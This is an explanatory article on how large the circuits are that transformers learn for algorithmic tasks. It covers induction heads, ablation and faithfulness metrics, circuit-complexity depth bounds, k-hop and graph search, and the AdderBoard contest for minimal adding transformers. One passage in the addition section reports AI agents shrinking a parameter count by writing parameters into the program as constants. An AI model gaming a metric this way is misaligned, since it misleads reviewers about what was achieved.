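# Size and structure of the circuits transformers learn for algorithmic tasks

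## What a circuit is and how its size is counted

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts something about it, usually the next symbol. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, so no engineer chooses the procedure it uses to reach an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the weights, and many of them start with small transformers trained on simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The components that perform the task, and the connections between them, form a circuit.

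We can ask how large these circuits are, whether they grow when the task gets harder, and how close training comes to the smallest possible solution. The answers depend a good deal on what we count and how we define "smallest".

An algorithmic task is a task whose correct answers follow from an exact, known procedure. Examples include addition, sorting, finding a path through a graph, and keeping track of a shuffled set of objects. Experimenters can generate as many examples as they need, check every answer, and compare what the network learned with good procedures from textbooks. The networks can also be tiny, sometimes with only a single layer. However, findings from a network that only adds may not apply to one that also performs many other tasks.

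Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Researchers often use it to check whether a network has learned the procedure or only something that gives the same answers on short inputs. Grokking is a jump, late in training, from memorizing answers to answering correctly on unseen inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, digits or other symbols. For each token in the input, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token and its position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information through it. The number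 of entries in the vector is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in circuit research, has 12 layers.

A standard layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), which move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores at position i into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. In a language model, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

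Elhage and colleagues observed that an attention head's computation has two parts that researchers can study separately. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them.

The second part of the layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each position separately and cannot fetch anything from the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (setting negative numbers to zero, for example), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the neurons. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into weights, shows that an MLP can compute any Boolean function of a set of bits exactly.

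### A worked example: the induction head

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines a small copying task. At each position, the network must output the token that came right after the most recent earlier copy of the current token. Given the string A B C A, the right output at the last position is B.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that does this as a pair of heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which always attends one position back and copies the token there into a spare part of the residual stream. If a marker for the start of the text stands before the first A, the positions hold the following after the first head has acted.

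| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Does the addition match A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | preceded by the start marker | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 4, it forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the information the first head added, so the keys come from tokens shifted one step back, as Elhage and colleagues describe. Only position 2 matches the query, so the head attends there and copies B, raising its score as the next token. The mechanism does not depend on which tokens A and B are, and Elhage and colleagues found that such heads work on repeated strings of random tokens.

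The circuit needs two layers. A head in the first layer can find the earlier A because the tokens match, but copying from that position yields A again. The next position holds the answer, B, but at that stage it contains only B and its place in the sequence, so a head can't find it by searching for A. An earlier step has to add information about the preceding A to that position. The circuit depth, the number of layers that must act one after another for the circuit to produce its answer, is therefore two, even inside a network of a hundred layers.

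Training does find this solution. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs to recall the label paired with an item earlier in the input. After training, a single diagonal stripe dominates the weights of each layer. The first layer's stripe links each position to the one before it, and the second layer's stripe links the query to the token that the first layer retrieved.

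### Nodes, edges and ablation

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole model as a graph and defines a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. A node is a component counted as one unit, and an edge is a connection between two nodes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) draws the induction circuit this way, with two nodes and one edge between them. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a head's output is available to all later layers, and edges also run between layers that are not adjacent.

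Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's performance on indirect object identification to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In this sentence-completion task, a simple, exact rule determines the next word. It should be the name that has appeared only once, so "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should be completed with "Mary".

Researchers find and test such circuits mainly by ablation, which removes a component by overwriting its output. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on an average level of input, which zeroing removes. Replacing the output with its average removes only what varies across the examples.

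An experimenter can ablate a circuit and see whether the behaviour collapses. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated a small number of induction heads in two open language models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing. The experimenter can also ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. This is the usual test of faithfulness, which is how far a circuit reproduces what the full model does, and for the same internal reasons. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues measure the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, then calculate what percentage of that gap remains when only the circuit is running.

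That percentage measures outputs and is much weaker evidence of how the model produces them. Ablation can also change the behavior being measured. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads copy the right name only after the regular name-copying heads are ablated.

The score also depends on how the ablation is done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that any ablation experiment involves, including how finely to divide the model, whether to remove nodes or edges, and what value to substitute. They compared seven published studies and found no two that made the same choices. Seemingly minor changes often gave the same circuit a very different score. No single replacement value works best in every case. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues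 (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that prunes edges automatically, and tested it on two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when they ablated with zeros, but did poorly when they substituted values from other inputs.

Superposition also complicates the count. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network's internal values encode, such as "this digit is a 7". Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results. This puts features under pressure to share. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in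 *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that even toy models have single neurons that stand for several concepts. Where that happens, the number of neurons in a circuit is a poor guide to the number of things the circuit computes.

### Units of size

Researchers report the size of a circuit in parameters, attention heads, neurons or edges. For modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, they also count Fourier frequencies, because the trained network represents numbers as waves and each frequency is a separable part of the calculation. Some researchers extract a program from the network and count its lines. They usually write the program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to attention and per-position steps in a transformer. Others prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy and measure the length of the proof, reasoning that someone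 who understands the mechanism can write a shorter proof than one that checks every input.

These units can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. For the induction circuit, Muşat and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of their model with 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of each item. They found that three numbers account for the circuit. Each number scales a whole block of a weight matrix, and each block has D nonzero entries. At D = 64, the circuit can correctly be described as two heads, one edge between heads, three numbers, or 192 nonzero weights in a model of 114,688. Counts of program lines and frequencies have no fixed conversion either, since one line may stand for a large matrix and one frequency may occupy many neurons.

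Circuit sizes may not be comparable even in the same unit. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts 2,041 possible edges in GPT-2 small, while Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 in the same model. The totals differ because edges can end at different inputs in the two graphs. If all the heads in a layer share one input, there are exactly 2,041 edges. If each of the 12 heads has separate query, key and value inputs, each layer has 36 attention inputs instead of one, and the total is 32,491. A circuit of 68 edges, the size ACDC found for a task of comparing years, would be 3.3% of the smaller graph but 0.2% of the larger. Percentages also depend on how components are counted. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but the paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each token position.

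Size also trades off against faithfulness, since a researcher can always remove more components by accepting a worse match to the model's behavior. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, therefore compares circuits only when they are equally faithful.

### Three senses of "minimal"

A "minimal" circuit can mean three things. It can be a pruned circuit, the smallest part of a trained model found to keep a chosen level of performance when the rest is removed. It can be the smallest transformer known to perform the task, measured by parameter count, whether its weights were learned or set by hand. Or it can be the theoretical minimum, the least depth or size that any network of a given class provably needs.

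A pruned circuit can be minimal in a stronger or weaker sense. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network of six components that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. The network outputs the XOR of the six components' values, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0, so the repeated terms cancel and the output is x₂.

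- The first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit: removing some component, here the first, breaks it.
- The first three are locally minimal, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Yet removing the second and third together does no harm.
- The second and fourth are subset-minimal. No removal of any kind leaves a working circuit.
- The first component alone is cardinally minimal, the smallest working circuit there is.

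Most practical searches stop at the weaker grades because the stronger ones take too much computation. Senthil Kumar notes that proving a 13-edge circuit is the smallest means checking 8,192 subsets, and that a 400-edge circuit has 2⁴⁰⁰. All four grades also apply only to one fixed set of weights. When Senthil Kumar alternated pruning with light retraining on indirect object identification, the circuit shrank to 24 heads, while the unmodified model needed 61 for matched accuracy. A large pruned circuit may therefore reflect how one model happened to learn the task more than it reflects the task itself.

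Someone may find a smaller transformer for a task than the smallest one known. A size record also needs a stated range of inputs. Yang and colleagues allow the number of parameters in a hand-built transformer to grow with the longest input it must handle, so we may not learn much about hundred-digit addition from a record for ten-digit addition.

A theoretical minimum size applies to every possible network in a class. Sanford and colleagues prove one for one-layer transformers on the induction task. Suppose such a transformer has h heads, dimension m and p bits of precision. Alice holds k secret bits, and Bob wants one of them, whose index only he knows. They form a string of n = 2k + 1 tokens by alternating Alice's bits with Bob's tokens. Bob's tokens are all 0 except for a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end of the string. A network that solves the induction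 task must output the wanted bit at the final question mark. In a single layer, Alice's tokens affect each head only through one weighted average and one total weight, so Alice can send Bob everything he needs to compute the output in about h × m × p bits. But she must send at least k bits to let Bob recover the bit at any index, so h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to the input length. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant dimension are enough, and the precision need grow only with the logarithm of the length.

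This shows that one layer must be enormous to perform induction on long inputs, but not quite that induction needs two layers. For this task the three senses nearly agree, since the hand-built solution that Sanford and colleagues cite, by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, has two layers with one head each, as does the network that Muşat and colleagues trained. One should not expect them to agree in general. Theoretical minima also depend on the unit counted. Sanford and colleagues bound a product, so a single very wide head could in principle make up for many narrow ones. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) counts only heads, whatever their width or precision, and cites a result that two narrow heads can solve tasks that one arbitrarily wide head cannot.

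Proofs of this kind often involve circuits in an older sense of the word. In complexity theory, a Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a function of a fixed number of bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Its wiring defines it, so it doesn't have to be discovered by ablation. Theorists use Boolean circuits to bound what a transformer of a given depth can compute. Their size differs greatly from that of interpretability circuits, because imitating a single attention head, which counts as one node in an interpretability circuit, may take a great many gates.

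## Theory: the least depth and size a task requires

To find the smallest network that can perform a task, theorists construct weights that perform it, which gives an upper bound, and prove that every smaller network fails, which gives a lower bound. For transformers with more than one layer, the constructions are usually solid, but the lower bounds usually rest on an unproved conjecture. Most of the minimum depths below could therefore be too high if the conjecture behind them is false.

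### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

The usual yardstick is the circuit class TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines it as the set of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a gate may read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the depth doesn't grow with the input length, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits provably can't compute a majority.

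A transformer with a fixed number of layers fits into TC⁰ because it processes all positions in parallel. Scoring two positions or running the MLP at one position is arithmetic on a few short numbers, which a small block of gates can do in constant depth. Only the weighted average inside an attention head draws on the whole input. It requires adding up n short numbers, which majority gates can also do in constant depth. Stacking these blocks layer by layer gives a circuit whose depth is proportional to the number of layers, so a longer input increases the circuit's width but not its depth.

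The argument assumes that every number inside the network has on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length. For a million tokens that is about 20 bits, enough to identify any position. With a constant number of bits, a head can't spread its attention evenly over a long input, and the model can compute only functions in AC⁰. Unlimited precision would make the model more powerful but is unrealistic. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report that the TC⁰ bound is essentially tight, since transformers with logarithmic precision can compute every function in TC⁰ if their width may grow polynomially with n.

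*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) points out that TC⁰ contains sorting and the multiplication and division of integers. Addition is easier than multiplication, so it is in TC⁰ too. For several standard algorithmic tasks, then, theory gives no reason to expect a deeper circuit as the lists or numbers get longer, though the circuit may have to be wider.

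### Tasks that seem to need more depth

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve when each gate has a bounded number of inputs, say two, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. A circuit of two-input gates needs about 20 levels just to connect a million inputs to the output. NC¹ contains TC⁰, because a tree of small gates can replace a majority gate. Most theorists believe NC¹ is strictly larger.

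In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open whether TC⁰ equals PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, so whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ was open as well. This may be settled soon, because in November AI systems proved several lower bounds that complexity theorists had failed to prove for decades, including that multiplying matrices takes more than quadratic time. Aaronson's November 25 survey of these results, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), does not include a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹.

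Two tasks that look equally sequential can fall on different sides of this line. Suppose a list of commands tells us when to flip a light switch. The final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a circuit with majority gates can compute in constant depth. Now suppose each command shuffles five cups. The order of the shuffles matters, and nobody knows how to reduce the problem to counting. Huang and colleagues cite David Barrington's 1986 theorem that deciding whether such a list of shuffles returns every cup to its place is NC¹-complete, which means that every problem in NC¹ translates into a problem about shuffles. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could solve the five-cup problem, such circuits could solve every problem in NC¹.

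If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track five cups through shuffle lists of every length. This limit is asymptotic, so a 12-layer network may well handle 20 shuffles, and the theorem doesn't give the length at which it will start to fail.

The limit is also a worst-case one, so a network could fail on only a tiny share of the inputs. *CEILING OF A TASK* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. The paper cites a result that puts the ceiling at the level of guessing for one version of the cup task. That version asks for the combined effect of shuffles drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, so guessing succeeds one time in 60. At logarithmic precision, this result must also depend on the conjecture, since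 an unconditional proof would separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

### Shortcuts by doubling

Logarithmic depth is enough for many step-by-step tasks. The cup task is an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. An automaton that processes symbols one at a time takes 1,000 steps on 1,000 symbols. But each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and we can combine these functions in any grouping as long as we keep their order. If we merge neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, ten rounds give the effect of the whole input.

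Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can simulate finite automata in logarithmic depth. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), it was unclear whether this depth is close to the minimum. The 2024 paper gives upper and lower bounds on the depth required for a different task, which extends the induction task from the previous section.

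In the k-hop task, the network applies the induction step k times. In the string b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last token is a. The most recent earlier a is at position 6, and the b after it, at position 7, is the answer for one hop. The second hop starts from that b. The most recent earlier b is at position 4, and the c after it is the answer for two hops. Each hop starts where the last one ended, so k hops appear to need k steps in sequence.

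Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded down. Each layer needs only one head, and the width doesn't grow with k or with the input length N. Precision is again on the order of log N bits. The theorem puts no limit on computation within a single position, including the MLP's. The constant width therefore limits how much information moves between positions, but the network could still need many parameters.

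For k = 8 the formula gives five layers. Suppose the hops from position 40 in a long input lead in turn to positions 37, 33, 30, 26, 21, 17, 12 and 5. The network has to output the token at position 5.

| Layer | Where the head at position 40 looks | What position 40 gains | Hops covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | the token before it | 0 |
| 2 | 37 | a pointer to 37 | 1 |
| 3 | 37 | a pointer to 33 | 2 |
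| 4 | 33 | a pointer to 26 | 4 |
| 5 | 26 | a pointer to 5, with the token there | 8 |

The first two layers form the ordinary induction circuit, except that the second head also copies the position number of the token it finds. After layer 2, every position holds a pointer to the position one hop away. In layer 3, position 40 follows its pointer to 37 and copies the pointer stored there, which leads to 33. Every other position does the same, so position 33 now points two hops away, to 26. In layer 4, position 40 copies that pointer from 33. After the same layer, position 26 holds a pointer to 5, which position 40 copies in layer 5. Each of these layers doubles the number of hops each pointer spans, which works only because all positions update in parallel.

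When k is not a power of two, each position carries another pointer for the leftover hops and updates it only in the layers that correspond to 1s in the binary form of k. The network still needs five layers for k = 11, which is 8 + 2 + 1, and it needs eleven layers for k = 1,000.

### The conditional half, and what width can buy

Unlike the construction, the claim that depth of order log k is also *necessary* depends on a conjecture. It comes from a comparison with distributed computing. In massively parallel computation, many machines each hold a small part of the input. They alternate between computing on their own and exchanging messages, and a protocol's speed is measured by the number of rounds. Sanford and colleagues show that a constant number of rounds can simulate each layer of a transformer that isn't too wide, so a very shallow transformer would give a very fast protocol.

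The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds that the machines need at least order log n rounds to decide whether a scrambled list of edges on n nodes forms one large cycle or two cycles of half the size. Nobody has found a protocol that needs fewer.

To connect this to k-hop, Sanford and colleagues write each of the k edges as a block of nine tokens that takes two hops to cross, and repeat the whole list k/2 times. The k hops then follow a walk along k/2 edges. If the graph is two cycles of k/2 nodes each, the walk returns to its starting node, but if it is a single cycle of k nodes, the walk ends on the far side. A transformer that solved k-hop in fewer than order log k layers could therefore tell the two cases apart in too few rounds.

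The lower bound holds only when the number of heads times the width is smaller than k by some polynomial factor, and when k grows as a power of the input length no greater than the square root. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, also describe the k-hop bound as conditional, and they call the match between transformers and parallel protocols coarse. Imitating a transformer on N tokens may take N² machines, so transformers could be strictly more powerful than protocols with about N. This wouldn't weaken the k-hop bound, because the conjecture behind it allows any polynomial number of machines.

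Conversely, transformers can imitate protocols. Finding the connected parts of a graph takes depth of order log D, where D is the largest distance between two nodes in the same part, and the width can be an arbitrarily small power of the input length. Under the cycle conjecture, this depth is again the best possible for narrow networks when D is at least a power of the input length. Liu and colleagues note that sorting has protocols with a constant number of rounds, which is consistent with its place in TC⁰.

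All these results depend on the width limits. They don't count the MLP's computation, so if the width reaches the input length, a single position can collect the entire input and its MLP can compute any answer at once, making additional depth unnecessary.

Recurrent networks, which read their input one token after another, need much more depth or width than transformers. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that such a network needs either k layers or a width of order N/k⁶ for k hops. It can't use the doubling trick because it can't perform lookups at all positions at once.

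### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can also gain depth by writing a chain of thought. Each token it generates becomes part of its input, so generating T tokens carries information through T forward passes in sequence. To track shuffled cups, the model can write down the arrangement after every shuffle. Each pass then only has to find the latest arrangement and the next shuffle, which a shallow network can do for any number of shuffles.

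The effect of a chain of thought on this bound depends on the chain's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta state that a model with logarithmic precision stays inside TC⁰ if its chain grows only with log n. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that a chain proportional to the input length is enough for NC¹-complete problems such as the five cups. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME, although that theorem covers a variant in which each head averages only over its top-scoring positions.

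Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs at least k chain-of-thought tokens to solve the k-hop task, unless the product of its number of heads, width and precision reaches order N/k⁶. About log k layers can therefore replace k chain-of-thought tokens. The paper leaves open how this tradeoff works for models that have several layers and also write a chain of thought.

The extra power of a chain of thought comes from its content. He et al. prove that accuracy can't exceed the task's ceiling if a finished chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or the question repeated. This holds for every fixed transformer at logarithmic precision, however it was trained, because a constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit. They also erased the chains of open reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH-500, and accuracy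 fell by 0.52 to 0.82. The theorem doesn't predict the size of this drop because the ceilings of those benchmarks are unknown.

### Searching a graph

Path finding involves depth, width and written steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which follows a path until it dead-ends and then backs up to try another branch. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph with N nodes, followed by the target and the starting node. The model then writes the nodes it visits, one per pass, including those it returns to when backing up. The paper includes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

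Ma and Sojoudi measure representation size, the same product of heads, width and precision as in the one-layer bound for induction. They prove that on dense graphs a single layer needs a representation size of order N² even to find the next node. The proof reuses the Alice and Bob game from the induction bound, but Alice now encodes one bit in the target of each edge, and a dense graph has on the order of N² edges.

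Two layers need only order N log N. The first layer copies the preceding token, so the token for an edge's target also records the edge's source. In the second layer, a forward head finds the edges that leave the current node and raises the scores of their targets, while cancelling the scores of nodes already in the trace. A competing backtracking head gives a smaller score to the node from which the search first reached the current one. Suppose the search reached node 4 from node 2, and edges lead from 4 to 7 and 9. If the trace already contains 7, its score cancels, 9 gets the high score and 2 the low one, so the model writes 9. Once the search has visited 9 as well, only node 2 has a score left, so the model backs up to it.

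The gap is in width, not in parameter count. Ma and Sojoudi note that the weight matrices have on the order of N² entries in both cases, and the list of edges in a dense graph is also that long. The two-layer figure is also close to the minimum, because any exact search has to track which of the N nodes it has visited, which alone takes about N bits.

Further layers let the model look ahead before it moves. For any L ≥ 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct an L-layer transformer that checks whether any unvisited neighbour lies within 2^(L−3) steps of the target and, if one does, moves to it. Counting the move itself, the horizon is 1 + 2^(L−3) steps, which is 5 for five layers and 129 for ten. The mechanism resembles the pointer doubling above, except that each edge carries the set of all nodes within reach, and each added layer doubles the radius of that set. Every position in this construction can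 attend to every other, including later ones. A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a shorter search, because the model tests only whether a neighbour is within range of the target and may pick one that isn't the closest. When the target is beyond the horizon, the model searches blindly as before.

### Whether training finds the solution

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will reach them or that a trained network with spare layers will use as few as it could. Sanford and colleagues found that the transformers they trained on k-hop followed the predicted depth, but this is an experimental result about one task.

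Proofs about training are rarer and need much stronger assumptions. Until recently they covered only tasks inside TC⁰. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent teaches a one-layer transformer to track states with a chain of thought, including under shuffles of five objects, which is an NC¹-complete task. How well the model handles problems longer than those it trained on depends on the task. On a clock face, exactly one rotation takes a given hour to another given hour, and for tasks of this kind a model trained on short problems also solves much longer ones. When the task is to follow one cup among five, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles take the cup from a given place to another. Shuffles with the same effect on the cup draw attention away from the relevant step, and the model succeeds only up to a constant multiple of its training length. Huang and colleagues prove that it can solve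 longer problems by training repeatedly on its own answers, doubling the length each time. The same small architecture can express both tasks, so the difference comes from training.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a model can learn their two-layer search through gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The signal for moving forward grows twice as fast as the signal for backing up, so the model comes to prefer an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one. Its loss tends to zero on every directed graph with N nodes, although it trains on only one graph under all possible relabellings of the nodes. In a simulation with 16 nodes, the trained model chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states tested, which came from 300 random graphs.

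However, the theorem assumes much of the solution. The first layer and the matrices that determine what the second layer copies are fixed in advance, so training adjusts only where the two competing heads attend. The result also depends on the starting values, some of which Ma and Sojoudi set slightly lower than others. If they all start out equal, then under one common convention for the derivative at zero, the backtracking head never becomes active, even though there are weights with which the same network would carry out the whole search.

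## Addition: hand-set weights against trained weights

Multi-digit addition allows a direct comparison of hand-set and trained weights, because contestants have spent much of 2026 trying to build the smallest transformer of each kind that can do it. "Smallest" here means the fewest parameters known to work. Most entries have a single layer, so they differ mainly in size rather than depth.

### What a sum requires

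According to Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs the AdderBoard leaderboard for addition, a network that adds has to line up the digits of each column, add each pair, and pass carries along. Transformers typically line up the digits with attention, add them in the MLP, and pass on the carry by writing the answer one digit at a time, with each written digit fed back as input.

Carrying is the awkward part. Take 4,738 + 5,262.

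| Column | Pair | Pair sum | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8, 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 3, 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7, 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4, 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two digits that add to 10 or more always produce a carry, and two that add to 8 or less never do. Two that add to 9 produce a carry only if they receive one. In 4,738 + 5,262, the units digits add to 10 and every other pair adds to 9, so the carry passes through every column and becomes the leading 1 of 10,000. If we change 5,262 to 5,261, no carry starts, and every digit of the answer changes, giving 9,999.

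The order in which a network writes the digits of a sum matters a great deal. If it starts with the units, it needs only the carry from the column it has just finished, whereas starting with the leading digit requires it to work out the entire chain of carries before it writes anything.

Long carry chains are rare in random sums. Among 10,000 random pairs of 10-digit numbers, we should expect about three in which a carry crosses four or more 9s in a row, and probably none in which it crosses six. A model can therefore pass a 99% accuracy test without handling long chains. AdderBoard's test program adds ten edge cases, which include the longest possible chains, but a model that failed all ten could still qualify.

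### The records

Papailiopoulos began by giving two AI coding agents the same prompt, which asked for the smallest trained transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out pairs. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people then joined in, many using their own agents.

AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-set models separately. The trained category allows any general-purpose training algorithm. In the hand-set category, a person or an AI agent chooses the weights by analysis. In both categories, the model must contain self-attention and output its answer one token at a time. The surrounding Python code must not do any of the adding, for example by keeping a carry in a variable.

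| Stage | Smallest trained | Smallest hand-set |
|---|---|---|
| First agent-built models | 6,080, then 1,644 | none |
| Late February 2026 | 311 | 36 |
| Leaderboard in April 2026 | 62 | 10 |
| Smallest reported since the contest began | 57 | 5 |

The 57-parameter model comes from *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a write-up from March. The April leaderboard lists only its 67-parameter predecessor. The five-parameter model dates from October. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed it from the rules alone in eight minutes, for $1.05. The model got all 10,010 sums right on each of three random test sets.

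### What counts as a parameter

Numbers this low depend on generous counting rules. AdderBoard counts a weight once, however many places use it. Ten of the weights in Zarechnev's model are each used in three different ways, so they add 10 to the total instead of 30. AdderBoard also excludes fixed position codes, following a convention that goes back to the original transformer paper. Zarechnev's model gets its digit positions from a fixed spiral, so the spiral's radius and slope don't count, even though someone had to choose them.

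The contestant alexlitz, who built the 36-parameter entry, explains in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* how much the parameter count depends on such choices. Counting every nonzero entry of the weight matrices gives 95. Leaving out identity matrices, which only copy their input, gives 36. Other conventions and small changes to the design would reduce the count to 28, about 22 or about 12. The code, published as *TinyAdder*, also includes a nine-parameter version that merges equal values and generates regular sequences with a function, which stretches the rules, according to a comment in the code.

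Reducing the parameter count further makes it meaningless. In a later session of Ganesan's project, agents cut the five parameters to one by writing the other four into the program as constants, and the adder worked exactly as before. The agents noted that a reviewer might object, and Ganesan's stricter count put the total back at five. Ganesan lists the previous record as 6, which is disputed, or 10 under strict rules. A similar contest run by the investment firm Paradigm also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, so its totals aren't comparable with AdderBoard's.

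### Adding with five weights

The five-parameter model represents each digit as an angle, like an hour on a ten-hour clock face. One parameter sets the angle between consecutive digits to a tenth of a full turn. The other four set how sharply attention focuses, how much one head's output is amplified, where the carry switches on, and how abruptly it does so.

The input is the first number with its units digit first, then a 0, the second number in the same order, and another 0. The model then writes its answer. Its position code repeats every 11 tokens, so all the digits in a column, including the answer digit, have the same code. Two heads can therefore find whole columns by position alone. One attends to the column the model is about to write, and the other to the column it has just finished.

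Suppose the model has written the units and tens of 4,738 + 5,262 and now needs the hundreds digit.

1. The first head averages 7 and 2 to get 4.5, and doubling this gives the pair sum, 9.
2. The second head takes the tens column, where the pair sum is 9 and the written digit is 0. It outputs a third of the difference, which is 3.
3. A gate compares this 3 with a threshold of 1.5. Since 3 is larger, the gate adds a carry of 1.
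4. The total is 10, which is a full turn of the clock and therefore the same angle as 0. The digit whose angle lies closest wins, so the model writes 0.

The second head can detect every carry because the difference between a column's pair sum and its written digit takes only four values. It is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. The written digit already includes the effect of any carry from further right, so the model never has to attend more than one column back.

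The network has only one layer, but a carry can cross all ten columns because it moves one column with each forward pass. The answer serves as a chain of thought, which works here only because the model writes the units digit first.

### Leaving the carry to the number format

The 36-parameter model has two layers and writes the leading digit first. It adds the values of the two numbers without calculating a carry and keeps the total as a single number inside the network.

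The model needs powers of ten to scale each digit by its place value. It gets them by lowering attention scores by a fixed amount for each step back in the text, a standard technique called ALiBi. Softmax turns a fixed drop in score into a fixed ratio of weights, so a suitable slope makes each position's weight a tenth of the next position's. A head in the second layer then averages over all the positions, counting the digits already written as negative. The result is the part of the sum still to be written, divided by the number of positions. Another head supplies the same division for the candidate digits, so both are on the same scale.

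The model then picks the digit d for which (d + 0.5) times the current place value is closest to the remainder. For example, if the remainder is 738 and the hundreds digit is next, the model picks 7, because 7.5 × 100 = 750 is closer to 738 than 650 or 850 is.

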